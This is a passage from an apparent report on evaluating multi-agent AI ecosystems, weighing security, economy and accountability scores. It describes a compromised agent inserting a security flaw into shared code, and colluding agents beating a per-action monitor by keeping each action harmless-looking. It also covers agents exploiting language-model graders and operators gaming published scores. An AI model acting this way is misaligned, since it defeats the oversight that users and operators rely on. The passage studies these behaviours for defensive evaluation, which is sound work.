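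*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much defences reduced the work that agents finished. In its main comparison, several agents fixed problems in shared software while a compromised agent tried to insert a security flaw. Only one of four defences detectably reduced the share of problems solved, by 9.2 percentage points. That defence used a separate model to summarise and clean the output of the agents' tools, which lost some information.

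A monitor that checked each action did better. It cut the compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, compared with 48% for the costly defence. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and solved about as many problems as before. (Retries also take time and computation, which the share of problems solved leaves out.)

Two colluding agents succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor, because each of their actions could look harmless on its own. If an evaluator averaged the two kinds of attack, the monitor would cut the success rate from 51% to 21% and look like a good general defence. But an attacker who could choose would collude, and would still succeed in 30% of runs. So combining results can mislead even within one dimension.

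This is inconclusive evidence that good security can require a smaller trade-off than the first study suggested. Hagag and colleagues present their trade-off results as demonstrations of what their software can test, and say that their fixed attacks probably make the defences look better than they are. Their agents also worked within a system that one operator could configure. In an open ecosystem, nobody can safely assume that agents are trustworthy, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists keeping collaboration efficient without that assumption as an open problem.

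### What existing frameworks propose

Shukla (2025), in *Evaluating Agentic AI Systems*, argues that evaluations focus too narrowly on measures such as task success and speed. The paper proposes five axes:

- capability and efficiency
- robustness and adaptability
- safety and ethics
- human-centred interaction
- economic viability and sustainability

This list is broader than most because it includes whether people trust a system and can work with it. But the proposal only outlines the experiments that would validate it. Later work uses the axes to detect unusual changes in running systems, which doesn't require ranking the systems.

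*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) proposes tests of safety, reliability and economic robustness for agents that trade on blockchains. It also compares more than 20 existing systems, but by features such as who holds the keys and whether users can recover from errors, rather than by measured scores on these three qualities. Averages can be dangerous here because an agent that is reliable on most days can still lose its principal's savings in a single day, and nobody can reverse a completed blockchain payment.

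Qi and colleagues reject a single global score. They recommend release conditions that depend on where an agent will work and how much harm it could do. Developers first set maximum levels for catastrophic events and rule violations, and a minimum level for the completeness of records. They then improve success rates, speed and cost only within those limits.

The agent has to pass a replay of known incidents, then tests of rare and hostile situations in a simulation or sandbox, and finally a trial on a limited amount of real traffic, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. Qi and colleagues also advise against averaging stress tests with ordinary tasks, because an agent could then win on average and still fail in rare situations that its developers could have foreseen.

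| Framework | Treatment of the dimensions | Application to data |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla | Five axes | Experiments outlined in the proposal |
| Algithami | Three pillars | Comparison of existing systems' features |
| Qi and colleagues | Limits first, then usefulness | Example limits, but no trial of the full procedure |
| EmbodiedGovBench | Average of four parts | Four robot systems in simulation |

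None of these applications covers an open ecosystem. The release conditions are the most useful starting point because they treat severe harm separately from ordinary performance. However, they depend on an organisation that can hold back a release, and nobody can hold back an open ecosystem. A marketplace can still refuse to admit an agent, and a principal can apply such conditions when deciding whether to let her own agent enter.

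### Minimum thresholds

A threshold allows compensation only above a certain level. If the threshold is 50 points on every dimension, A fails on accountability, while B and C pass and C has the higher average. If the threshold is 55, only B passes.

C's security score is exactly 50, so a small measurement error could decide whether it passes. An evaluator can require the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the threshold. This protects users but makes passing harder for small platforms that can't afford large tests.

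Showing that a system meets a strict limit on rare events takes a lot of evidence. Qi and colleagues mention a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% as an example for high-risk uses. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a catastrophe.

Thresholds make most sense for harms that nobody can undo or compensate for. A slightly higher price doesn't need a threshold, since buyers can weigh it against better service.

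### Trade-off curves

An operator can usually adjust a defence, so one pair of scores describes only one setting. In *ORBIT*, raising the monitor's threshold for blocking an action eliminated the false alarms, but the compromised agent's success rate went back up from 12% to 30%. A curve showing the scores at many settings would let a shop with cheap goods and a shop with expensive goods choose different settings from the same data.

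To draw the curve, the evaluator plots each setting's security against the useful work it allows, then removes any setting that is worse than another on both. The remaining settings are the ones worth choosing between. On average in the laboratory study, one of the memory defences did better than every other option on both measures, so choosing it involved no trade-off.

The results were different for GPT-4 Turbo alone. The memory of refusing gave 94% robustness and 64% cooperation, while the instructions to stop the spread gave 100% and 43%. Someone who cared only about robustness might choose the instructions, but the 6-point gain comes from two of 36 runs. A curve therefore needs error bars, or people will give up some of one measure for a gain in another that may not exist.

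### Scores for each affected group

An average over participants can hide a trade-off between people. A's economy score of 80 could be the average of 95 for the two-thirds of buyers with expensive agents and 50 for the rest. Project Deal found such a gap between people with stronger and weaker models, and those with the weaker model didn't notice it.

The evaluator should report results separately for buyers, sellers, people with weaker agents, and outsiders who never chose to take part. Outsiders are the easiest to leave out because they have no account on the platform and don't appear in its satisfaction surveys. The evaluator should also oversample small groups, since a random sample of 1,000 users contains only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of all users.

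### Who chooses the weights?

These groups would also disagree about what matters. A platform earns fees from trade, a business that deploys agents may fear fraud most, and users may care about everything equally. Outsiders gain nothing from cheaper trades, but they can suffer from an attack and need someone to answer for it. The weights below are invented, but they fit these interests:

| Group | Security | Economy | Accountability | Best ecosystem |
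|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | C (78) |
| Deploying business | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A (74) |
| Users | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | C (67) |
| Outsiders | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | B (60) |

C wins with two votes if each group has one vote, but A beats C by 65.6 points to 64.3 if the groups average their weights. Consulting everyone is a fairer way to choose weights, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers and whether a single platform should count as much as a million users.

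Within one organisation, the owner can set the weights, although people outside it may bear the consequences. A marketplace operator can negotiate the weights with participants and publish them in its terms. In an open environment, no one has the authority to set weights for everybody. The evaluator can instead publish the measures separately and let readers apply their own weights, and regulators can set minimum thresholds for harms to outsiders, whom no participant represents.

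Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the scores, because someone who has already seen the scores for A, B and C can choose weights that rank any of them first.

### When the score becomes a target

Operators will change their behaviour once a published score affects their business. Suppose ecosystem B can gain 10 points for economy by spending €10,000 on lower fees, or 10 points for accountability by spending €100,000 on handling disputes. Either option raises the plain average by 3.3 points, so its operator will cut fees. With a profile, readers can still see that accountability hasn't improved.

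A profile that reports each measure separately is harder to game in this way, but operators can still game individual measures. If a regulator requires platforms to compensate 90% of complainants within 30 days, a platform can meet the target by making complaints harder to file. A survey of buyers would reveal this only if the platform can't choose who takes part.

Qi and colleagues warn that a language model used as a grader may accept a plausible explanation for an unsafe action, and that agents can learn to exploit this. For firm rules, such as a spending limit, they recommend fixed checks that don't depend on what the agent writes about itself.

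A platform can also pass without improving by taking the test repeatedly. If an unsafe platform has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, taking five independent tests and submitting the best result raises its chance of passing to 67%. A regulator should therefore register each test in advance and count every result.

Keeping the weights secret would make the score harder to game, but the people it affects could not then challenge it. It is better to publish the weights and thresholds and keep only the test cases secret, as in a private holdout.
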